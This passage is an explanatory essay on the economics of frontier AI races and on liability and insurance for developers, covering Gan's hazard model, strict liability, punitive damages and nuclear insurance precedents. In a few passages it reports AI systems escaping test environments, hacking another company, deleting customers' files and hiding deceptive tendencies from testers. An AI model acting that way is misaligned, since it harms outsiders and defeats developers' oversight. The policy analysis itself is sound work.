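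A leader that pauses therefore gives safety time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms advance together at the speed of safety, and racing when both go at top speed for ever. Which of these can last depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms can keep racing, and permanent pacing cannot last.
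- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and permanent racing cannot.
- In between, either can last.

Here α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast it shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range covers hazards from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh take a hazard of 0.9 and give one firm a small lead. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival will start pacing once it has caught up, the leader earns more by slowing down. In this range, better assurance about a rival's plans could stop the race without any change to profits or risks.

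The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with β, the amount that a rival's progress takes from a firm's profits. If rivals took nothing from each other (β = 0), the range would disappear. This suggests judging a real market by how much a developer loses in profit when a competitor improves.

Knowing about a rival's progress usually makes the race safer in this model. When firms can hide new capabilities for a time, a firm that breaks away builds a larger lead before the other can respond. In part of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in an earlier model, where later information pushes the most advanced technology further into danger. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result mainly because their teams choose only once and cannot react to what they learn. Real developers release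 models every few months and can change their plans, so the newer result seems a better guide, at least until someone is close to a decisive lead.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* consider only their own profits, so a hazard low enough for them to keep racing could still be far too high for everyone else.

### Gan's estimate of what the contest adds

None of these models estimates the risk for today's AI industry. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify one possible future in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (preprint, November 2026). He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of the output.

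The paper covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between research on capability, research on safety, and serving customers. The safety share stays at 5%, and each lab picks one capability share for the whole period. At full speed, the capability share is 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as assumptions rather than estimates.

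Danger in the model comes both from using powerful systems and from training stronger ones. Gan measures it as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The 75% scenario has a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

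Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also makes this point and adds that testing for danger is much less useful if a developer won't stop when a test finds it. But slowing down also lengthens exposure to each dangerous system. At full speed in Gan's scenario, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percentage points through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 2.6 points through longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and nobody in the model would slow down.

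#### The hurdle for one more month

A lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The hazard reduction here is the one that would follow if every lab delayed by a month. The symbols mean:

- N is the number of labs. Gan uses 3.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. He uses 0.25% a month.
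- κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. He uses 0.075 a month, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn at the end of the takeoff. He uses 0.5. (It has nothing to do with the π of geometry.)

The first part of the formula is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The sum is 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under a common rule, a limit that binds all competing developers at once, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much risk reduction for the same month of delay.

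To see where the formula comes from, suppose each of three labs will have a business worth $1 trillion if it survives the takeoff, and one of them will also win a prize of $3 trillion. When the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each has $2 trillion at stake. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion. Getting paid a month earlier is worth another $5 billion. A lab that delays by a month while the others don't therefore gives up $55 billion.

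In return, the lab makes its own research safer, but that research accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. If a month's delay by all three labs would lower the hazard by 8.25%, a month's delay by one of them lowers it by 2.75%. That protects $55 billion of the lab's $2 trillion, so it just breaks even. When all three have to wait, none falls behind the others, so the cost to each lab falls to $5 billion. Each also gets the full reduction in hazard, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough to break even.

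#### Two, three and four labs

Each lab keeps slowing down until another month is no longer worth it. Gan reports these results for the 75% scenario:

| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
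| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Full open publication | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

"No contest" means a head start does not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. "Full open publication" means every lab publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them towards danger together, so each lab considers the whole hazard of its own work. Labs would choose the same pace without any rule.

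Real publication would fall short of this, because a lab can keep some research private and keep a head start by publishing the rest late. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. He also treats the catastrophe as AI escaping its developers' control, so his result doesn't cover criminals or terrorists using what the labs publish.

The common rule that looks extremely effective in the table is close to a ban on capability research. Labs would use only 0.06% of their compute for that research for nearly six years. The takeoff ends at all only because compute in the model doubles every six months and is nearly 3,000 times as large by then. Developers might not be able to raise the money for that much compute if their models had almost stopped improving. If the common rule may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only from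 75% to 47%.

The result for four labs has another weakness. Each lab spends 95% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, which leaves none for customers. The model allows this because sales during the takeoff don't count towards a lab's payoff. A developer with compute bills like Anthropic's could not give up its sales for long, so a fourth competitor would probably add less speed than Gan's figures suggest.

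He also assumes here that the same total hazard is split among more labs, so an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases he calculates, from one lab to five.

The 8.3% also partly reflects Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. He chose the value of κ that makes them do so, rather than measuring how much a head start is worth in the real AI market. If a head start is worth half as much, the three labs spend only 8% of their compute on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. The formula is more useful than the figure because readers with better evidence about any of the four inputs can use it to recalculate the result.

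#### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule because they are in a contest for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the other two (the externality). Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, which leaves the contest responsible for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two effects multiply each other. Its average share across the two orders is 65%.

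Gan repeats the calculation with a lower, more cautious assumption of a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The risk is now 25% when labs race and 3.8% under a common rule, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest accounts for 69% of that gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. At this level of danger, the externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest on average.

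Gan cannot make his model fit at all with a probability below about 12%, because a month of delay then saves so little that labs would use more than half their compute for research even with no prize to compete for. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. They don't refute his scenario, because they don't cover a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future. But a legislator who believes a figure between 5% and 10% cannot use the model to conclude that competition is the main problem.

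The model also leaves labs unable to react to each other once the takeoff begins, which is the very thing that lets firms hold back in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Gan's racing labs may therefore be more reckless than real ones. (He also uses the model to argue that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, and that the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026 would not slow the race.)

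### Experiments with people

Economists often test models like these by having volunteers play the game for real money. An AI race would be easy to turn into such a game. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, players advance towards a goal in rounds and can go faster by skipping safety steps. Whoever finishes a round first gets a small reward, and whoever reaches the goal first gets a much larger one.

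Teesside University describes a project to run paid experiments of this kind, including tests of punishments for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour, and safety agreements. The project description says earlier work on the subject was mainly theoretical. There seem to be no published results on AI yet, so the models' numbers can't be compared with experimental ones.

Laboratory experiments could show whether people cut more corners when they learn that a rival is close, or when a third player joins. But they can't show how a chief executive would weigh a trillion-dollar prize against a small chance of dying, because the volunteers play for only a few dollars.

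### The case that competition makes AI safer

Competition might also lower the risk, because it lets customers leave a developer whose models are unreliable, whereas a monopolist can be careless and keep its sales. Rivals also have a reason to publicize each other's failures.

None of the models above can be used to test this argument. Armstrong and colleagues include no customers, and Gan leaves out revenue during the takeoff. If customers paid more for safer AI systems, an extra month of testing would bring in some revenue as well as costing money, so delay would be easier to justify.

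But customers mostly pay for their own protection, and only against faults they can notice. If a model writes broken code, an engineer notices within days. Competition for customers does little to prevent a rare failure that kills people other than the customer.

A model that ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files is a bad product, and the same tendency in a much more capable model could be catastrophic. Work that fixes the first problem may help with the second. Competition on reliability therefore helps most if dangerous behaviour shows up early, in mild forms that customers dislike, and helps little if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious harm. The evidence so far is not very encouraging, since Anthropic's largest customers did not cut their spending after the break-ins by its models, though they may have thought the incidents had nothing to do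 with the product they were buying.

A separate argument is that a single leading company could do lasting harm even if its AI followed instructions exactly. A company that controlled AI capable of replacing most human workers could end up with much of the world's income, and governments that depended on it for revenue or defence would find it hard to regulate. Workers and voters would also lose bargaining power.

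The race models leave out this harm. With one lab (N = 1), Gan's formula gives a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule, so a monopoly looks as safe as a perfect agreement. The model includes only the labs' own payoffs, not what customers pay, what happens to everyone else in a catastrophe, or what the winner might do with its power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers improve welfare in some circumstances, but that result also concerns a trade-off between speed and safety.

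A monopolist could spend six months on testing without losing its market position. But it might not use the time well, and it would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders. A rule that slows several competing developers keeps more of the benefits of competition than a merger does, so there is a stronger case for changing what developers compete on than for reducing their number.

### Signs of a dangerous race

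The models and the objections to them suggest what to look for in the real industry.

| What to look at | Ordinary competition | Dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| What being first brings | Sales until someone releases a better model | A lead that grows by itself |
| Response to a rival's release | Lower prices or better service | Less testing before the next release |
| Effect of a rival's progress | The market grows for everyone | Each gain is another developer's loss |
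| Unreleased models | Little better than the public ones | Far ahead, and hidden from rivals |
| Who suffers from failures | Customers, who can leave | People with no say in the matter |

Testing before release is the most direct evidence of whether competition is reducing safety effort. An investigator with access to a developer's records could compare testing times for models released within a month of a rival's with those for its other models. Shorter testing after a rival's release would be a bad sign. The developer might have a good explanation, such as faster tests, so the investigator should also check whether it skipped tests or released models with known faults. Outsiders can usually see only the release dates, which aren't enough for this comparison.

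Evidence about the value of being first is easier to get. Leads have been short so far, which mostly suggests ordinary competition. In Gan's model, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.25. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead grow from one generation of models to the next. An analyst can watch for this by measuring how long rivals take to match each new model. If that time gets longer over several generations, being first has become more valuable.

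Anthropic's shortage of compute also reduces the competitive pressure on it for now. When a rival's new model draws customers away, Anthropic could not have served some of them anyway, so it loses less by waiting than it would if it had spare capacity.

Public statements are weaker evidence, but they can show which kind of race the leaders think they are in. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of the most capable AI, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The Harris School of Public Policy reports Bueno de Mesquita saying that a company caught in a race it would rather not run would be expected to ask for a rule that binds everybody. An established company that wants to keep newcomers out would be expected to do the same, but the details of the rule can help to distinguish the two motives. A limit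 on the largest training runs mostly restrains the leaders, while an expensive licence for every developer mostly restrains their challengers.

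## Making developers pay for harm: liability and insurance

A developer that has to compensate the people it harms has a financial reason to protect them, even if they aren't its customers. Liability is the legal duty to pay such compensation, and tort law sets out when strangers owe it to each other. The prospect of paying can change decisions before any harm occurs. For example, a landlord who would have to pay for a fire is more likely to fit smoke alarms.

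### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken and show that skipping it caused the harm. Some American courts define reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the early-release example, $3 billion of testing cuts expected harm by $15 billion, so a developer that skips the testing is negligent.

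A court would rarely have such figures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that courts mostly compare the defendant's conduct with the best practice in the industry. That is a weak standard for companies in a race, because if every developer cuts its testing to two weeks, two weeks becomes the norm against which a court judges each of them.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A court doesn't have to judge the precautions, but it still has to decide whether the rule covers the activity, whether the developer caused the harm, and how much the developer owes. American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as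 examples, and argues for treating frontier AI development the same way.

Either rule gives a developer with unlimited money a reason to do the testing, but only strict liability makes it pay for the $5 billion of expected harm that remains afterwards. Suppose early release were worth only $7 billion. Under a negligence rule, the developer would spend $3 billion on testing, owe nothing for any accident, and release the model for a gain of $4 billion. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $5 billion for harm. Releasing early would then leave it $1 billion worse off, so it would wait, which would be better for society.

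### The judgment-proof problem

Developers have limited money, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a limit changes an injurer's behaviour. In a simplified version of his model, the injurer spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the accident causes a loss of ℓ. Society is best off when x + p(x)ℓ is as small as possible. But an injurer under strict liability can't lose more than its assets, y. If y is smaller than ℓ, the injurer minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are low enough.

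Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The company treats a meltdown as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and then run it carelessly.

The early-release example has the same result. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, as some investors valued Anthropic in October, its owners expect to lose $3 billion, which is still less than the $10 billion they gain. A stricter liability rule has no effect, because the owners already stand to lose their whole stake in the company.

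This problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, testing lowers the same $1.5 trillion developer's expected loss from $3 billion to $0.75 billion. The $2.25 billion saved is less than the testing costs, so the developer doesn't test. Under negligence, testing saves the whole $3 billion, because a careful developer owes nothing. This assumes that the damages, rather than the catastrophe itself, would ruin the company. A developer would have to be worth more than $2 trillion to choose testing under strict liability, but only more than $1.5 trillion under negligence. The advantage disappears if the court can't tell how much testing was enough.

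*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage that find strong signs of the judgment-proof problem, including one by Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling, where compulsory insurance reduced it. The companies involved were mostly small and could go bankrupt over a polluted site. A frontier developer can pay for accidents of that size. It would be unable to pay only if the harm were enormous, and in the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it.

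### Punitive damages for near misses

If a court can't collect enough after a catastrophe, it could collect more after smaller accidents. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil would use them to charge a developer for a catastrophe that its system might have caused but didn't.

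The basic logic fits in one line:

punitive award = expected harm the developer would never pay for ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful claim

In the early-release example, expected harm is $20 billion and the developer already faces $3 billion of it, which leaves $17 billion. Suppose early release also brings a 10% chance of a lesser accident, caused by the same flaw, that does $200 million of damage. The punitive award for that accident would have to be $170 billion, because a 10% chance of paying $170 billion is an expected cost of $17 billion. The developer would then face the full expected harm and delay the release.

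The award grows as lesser accidents become rarer, until the company can't pay that either:

| Chance of a lesser accident | Award needed | Most the company can pay | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $170 billion | $170 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $1.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $18 billion |
| 0.3% | $5.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion |

In the last row the developer releases early, because $7.5 billion is less than the $10 billion it gains. It would break even if the chance of a near miss were about 0.47%, so punitive damages work here only if near misses are at least twice as likely as the catastrophe. They don't work for a model that behaves well until it does something disastrous.

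#### Suppressing the warning and leaving the danger

A developer can also respond by preventing only the lesser accidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). If a developer had to pay large damages for such break-ins, it might cut its test computers off from the internet. That would stop the break-ins, but its models would be just as inclined to attack other systems when they had the chance.

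Weil accepts that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent more of the lesser harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants the formula to depend heavily on "elasticity", meaning how much the catastrophic risk falls when the lesser harm falls. If a 10% cut in break-ins typically came with an 8% cut in catastrophic risk, the elasticity would be 0.8 and the award would be large, whereas a 0.5% cut in catastrophic risk would make the award small. Elasticity is the right quantity to ask for, but nobody has measured it for any AI system.

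Large awards also give developers a reason to hide incidents. An accident inside a laboratory may harm no outsider, in which case nobody can sue and only the developer has a record of it. A business that is harmed may prefer a quiet settlement to a public trial, especially if it is the developer's customer or supplier.

#### Causation and proof

The victim of a lesser accident has to show who caused it. Developers supply frontier models to other companies, which add their own instructions and tools before offering them to users. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. The company that adapted the model may also have switched off a safeguard. Each defendant can blame the others, and the developer holds the evidence about the model itself.

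For punitive damages, the court must also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the example, lowering the estimate of the added chance from 0.2% to 0.05% cuts the award from $170 billion to $42.5 billion. Respectable expert witnesses could give either estimate, and a jury has no good way to choose between them.

#### What American courts will allow

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary for a general audience, identifies two gaps in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, usually when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil is confident in this description of the law. He calls his proposed changes much more controversial, but attributes most of the opposition to people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the political feasibility of the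 changes.

The US Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are a more serious obstacle than that suggests. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. With compensation of $200 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $1.8 billion, about 1% of the award in the example. Courts may consider harm that could have happened to the person suing, but most of the potential harm in a near-catastrophe would fall on other people. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A state legislature couldn't override these constitutional limits, although it could remove the need to prove malice.

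Some legal scholars who take AI risk seriously want tort law to play only a supporting role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Liability would do so if developers could pay and courts could calculate the damages. Both conditions are plausible for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, but for larger ones the gap-filling view fits current law better.

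### How insurance could act before the harm

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has its own reasons to prevent it. It can charge careful customers less. It can make cover conditional on certain precautions, send inspectors, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. It can also refuse cover altogether, which is a powerful threat when a business can't operate without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports demand proof of insurance, so the tankers had nowhere to unload and Iran's exports plunged, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

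Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell found that an injurer that buys full cover takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, cover may leave the injurer less careful than before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion about laws that force people to buy cover.

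Such a law may be necessary because a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion could buy cover for a $10 trillion catastrophe, 85% of the premium would go toward losses that the victims would otherwise bear, so the developer's owners would gain nothing from that share.

Insurers don't sell that much cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most that one company can buy at about $20 billion. A fair premium for a 0.2% chance of paying out $20 billion is $40 million, far less than the $10 billion that early release earns. Even if the developer could buy cover equal to all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, the fair premium would be only $2.2 billion.

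The insurer has little reason to insist on testing to guard against the catastrophe either. Testing would reduce its expected payout by $30 million but cost the developer $3 billion, so both would prefer a slightly higher premium to testing. Rules on insurers' capital don't necessarily change this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and an event with a 0.2% chance each year, or one year in 500, is rarer than that.

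An insurer has much more reason to prevent accidents it would have to pay for in full than larger ones it could only partly cover. A 10% chance of a $20 billion accident adds $2 billion to a fair premium, enough to make some testing worthwhile. Like Weil's proposal, insurance therefore reduces catastrophic risk only if the precautions against large but insurable accidents also work against much larger ones.

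### When insurers have reduced harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on many industries to examine when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, but says the firm didn't pay for the research. To judge whether insurance will help, he first asks whether companies are taking too little care, and then whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct it.

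| Industry or risk | What insurers did | Why it worked or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and set premiums by the results | One specialist insurer, exposed to very large claims |
| Cars | Paid for crash research; drivers who agreed to monitoring became 30% safer | A few big insurers could share the cost |
| Oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Appear to have reduced accidents | Losses were large enough to deserve attention |
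| Cyberattacks | Hired lawyers who buried damaging findings | Avoiding blame was cheaper than preventing harm |
| Asbestos | Paid claims decades after the exposure | Premiums rose too late to change behaviour |
| Terrorism | Withdrew affordable cover after September 2001 | Nobody had prepared for losses of that kind |

Trout concludes that insurers do best with rare, severe accidents that harm people other than the customer. They give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, and mutual insurers, which belong to the companies they cover, have the best record. A single insurer also has more reason to fund safety research than competing insurers do, because no rival can use the results to undercut it. Clear, strict liability helps because it leaves less room to escape blame through legal manoeuvres. Rapid changes in technology or law make an insurer's job harder, as does deliberate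 misuse, where Trout accepts that insurance can't replace policing.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has only a few large developers, their accidents could harm many outsiders, and competition gives them reasons to take too little care. But the technology changes every few months, the law is unsettled, and some of the worst dangers involve criminals. Trout concludes that insurance has considerable potential here, but that the market is unlikely to realize it by itself. He recommends a law requiring a few major developers to buy insurance for catastrophic accidents only, preferably from a mutual that they own together. He would forbid a developer to use a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would then never leave the company. He thinks a broad requirement covering everyday AI errors would achieve less, since customers and existing policies already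 deal with many of those.

Trout finds little sign that the largest developers are judgment-proof. This seems to contradict the early-release example, but the two consider accidents of different sizes. Trout asks whether a developer could pay $20 billion, which is about the most insurers could cover. Google and Meta clearly could. He thought Anthropic might not be able to when it was worth about $60 billion, but by September 2026 it held more than twice that amount in cash. All of them are judgment-proof against a loss of $10 trillion. Trout hopes that preventing insurable disasters will also help prevent uninsurable ones. His industry comparisons can't test this, because none of those industries has had an accident on the scale of $10 trillion.

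### Nuclear power as a precedent

In the 1950s American power companies wanted to build nuclear reactors, but no insurer would cover them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It limited how much a reactor's owner could owe after an accident and made insurance compulsory. At first the government promised up to $500 million on top of about $60 million from private insurers. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

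The current system pays for an accident in layers:

- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all American reactors share the rest. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge for legal costs, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million.
- With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do.

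In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065. The private insurance paid about $70 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no American accident has come near the limit. But a worse accident could exceed it many times over. Japan's government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at around ten times the American limit.

The shared layer gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. This would be useful in a race between AI developers. If Google had to help pay for an accident at OpenAI, it would have a reason to check that OpenAI tested its models. But each pledge would have to be much larger than in the nuclear industry, because only five developers would share the bill. To reach $16 billion, each would have to pledge about $3.2 billion, which is less than a month and a half of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter.

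The evidence that Price-Anderson made reactors safer is encouraging but indirect. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the compulsory private cover, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants, and adjusts each plant's premium with an "engineering rating factor" based on what the inspectors find. Trout notes that insurers began to study the risk seriously only after the government pushed them into covering it.

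These are signs of effort, but it is harder to show that they prevented accidents. Every commercial reactor in the United States must be insured, so there is no uninsured group to compare with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects the plants, and the owners have inspected each other's since Three Mile Island. Insurance, regulation or the owners' own inspections could account for the improvement in safety since then. The liability cap may also reduce safety, since it relieves owners of responsibility for the largest losses.

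An AI insurer would find it harder to copy nuclear insurers' inspections. Nuclear engineers know which valves and pumps to check, and a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. There is no agreed way to inspect an AI model for a hidden tendency to deceive its testers, and developers will release the next model before an insurer has collected much data on the current one.

### Insurers are backing away

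So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to remove AI-related damage from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialists sell AI cover, but they cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI before covering them, which is closer to what advocates of insurance have in mind.

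An exclusion does little for safety because it applies to every AI model alike. A business that chooses a safer model gets no cheaper cover, so the model's developer wins no extra customers. CSIS blames insurers' lack of information. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Shavell's analysis predicts that cover will make companies less careful in this situation. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

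The developers have little insurance. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million in coverage for new AI risks by late 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. Besides warning that a catastrophe may be uninsurable, Anthropic tells shareholders that it may be unable to insure some other AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

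### The law in the United States and Europe

American liability law is mostly state law, and negligence is the usual rule for accidents. Strict liability can apply to defective products, but courts are still working out whether an AI model counts as a product. Courts also often judge whether a design is defective by asking if a safer one was practical, which involves much of the same argument about reasonable care as a negligence case. Strict liability can also apply to abnormally dangerous activities, but no court has yet treated training a frontier model as one.

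Athrappully reports that a developer in California cannot defend itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The directive also removes the option member states had to cap a producer's total liability.

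But the directive compensates only individuals, and mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company couldn't use it if an AI agent attacked its servers. Producers can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers who admit that they don't fully understand their models may be tempted to use this defence. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

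### Suing before the catastrophe

Some plaintiffs are now asking courts to stop developers before harm occurs. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups argue that the companies knowingly build systems they cannot reliably control, and cite the executives' own warnings as evidence.

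An order of this kind would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it doesn't depend on what a developer can pay. It would also bind five competitors at once, so none would fall behind the others, although developers outside the case could catch up. But private plaintiffs suing under the California law must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult here because most of the harm alleged in the complaint lies in the future. A judge may also be reluctant to decide how capable AI should be allowed to become.

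State governments are better placed to sue, and some have made narrower demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's request is still pending and that OpenAI would prefer rules for the whole industry. These state cases mostly concern ordinary harm to users, such as encouragement of self-harm. A court could award damages for that harm and still refuse to restrict development.

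### Choices for a legislator

A liability law for frontier AI has to set the standard developers must meet. Under strict liability, victims don't have to argue over whether a developer followed good practice, and developers and insurers find it harder to avoid paying through legal manoeuvres. Trout adds that under a negligence rule, a single dominant insurer might try to keep the industry's standards low, since higher ones would expose its customers to more claims. But a negligence rule can give a developer reason to take care when its assets are too small for strict liability to do so. A legislature could combine the two rules by making developers strictly liable for large accidents and imposing extra damages on those that skipped specified tests. If the law lists the tests, a judge doesn't have to decide how much care was enough.

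A cap on liability makes insurance easier to arrange, because the insurer knows the most it could have to pay. It also weakens deterrence. If the law limited damages to $20 billion, the developer in the early-release example would expect to pay $40 million in damages instead of $3 billion. A cap therefore makes sense only if the public gets something valuable in return, such as inspections by people with the power to stop a release.

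Compulsory cover needs a minimum amount and a rule about who has to buy it. Weil wants the requirement to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement by Harvard College (2026). This would spare small companies with harmless models. Shavell's alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, which keeps a company's own money at stake but can shut out newcomers with little money. Legislators also need to decide what happens if no insurer offers cover, because without an exception the requirement becomes a ban on the most capable models. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should choose it openly rather than leave it to the insurance market.

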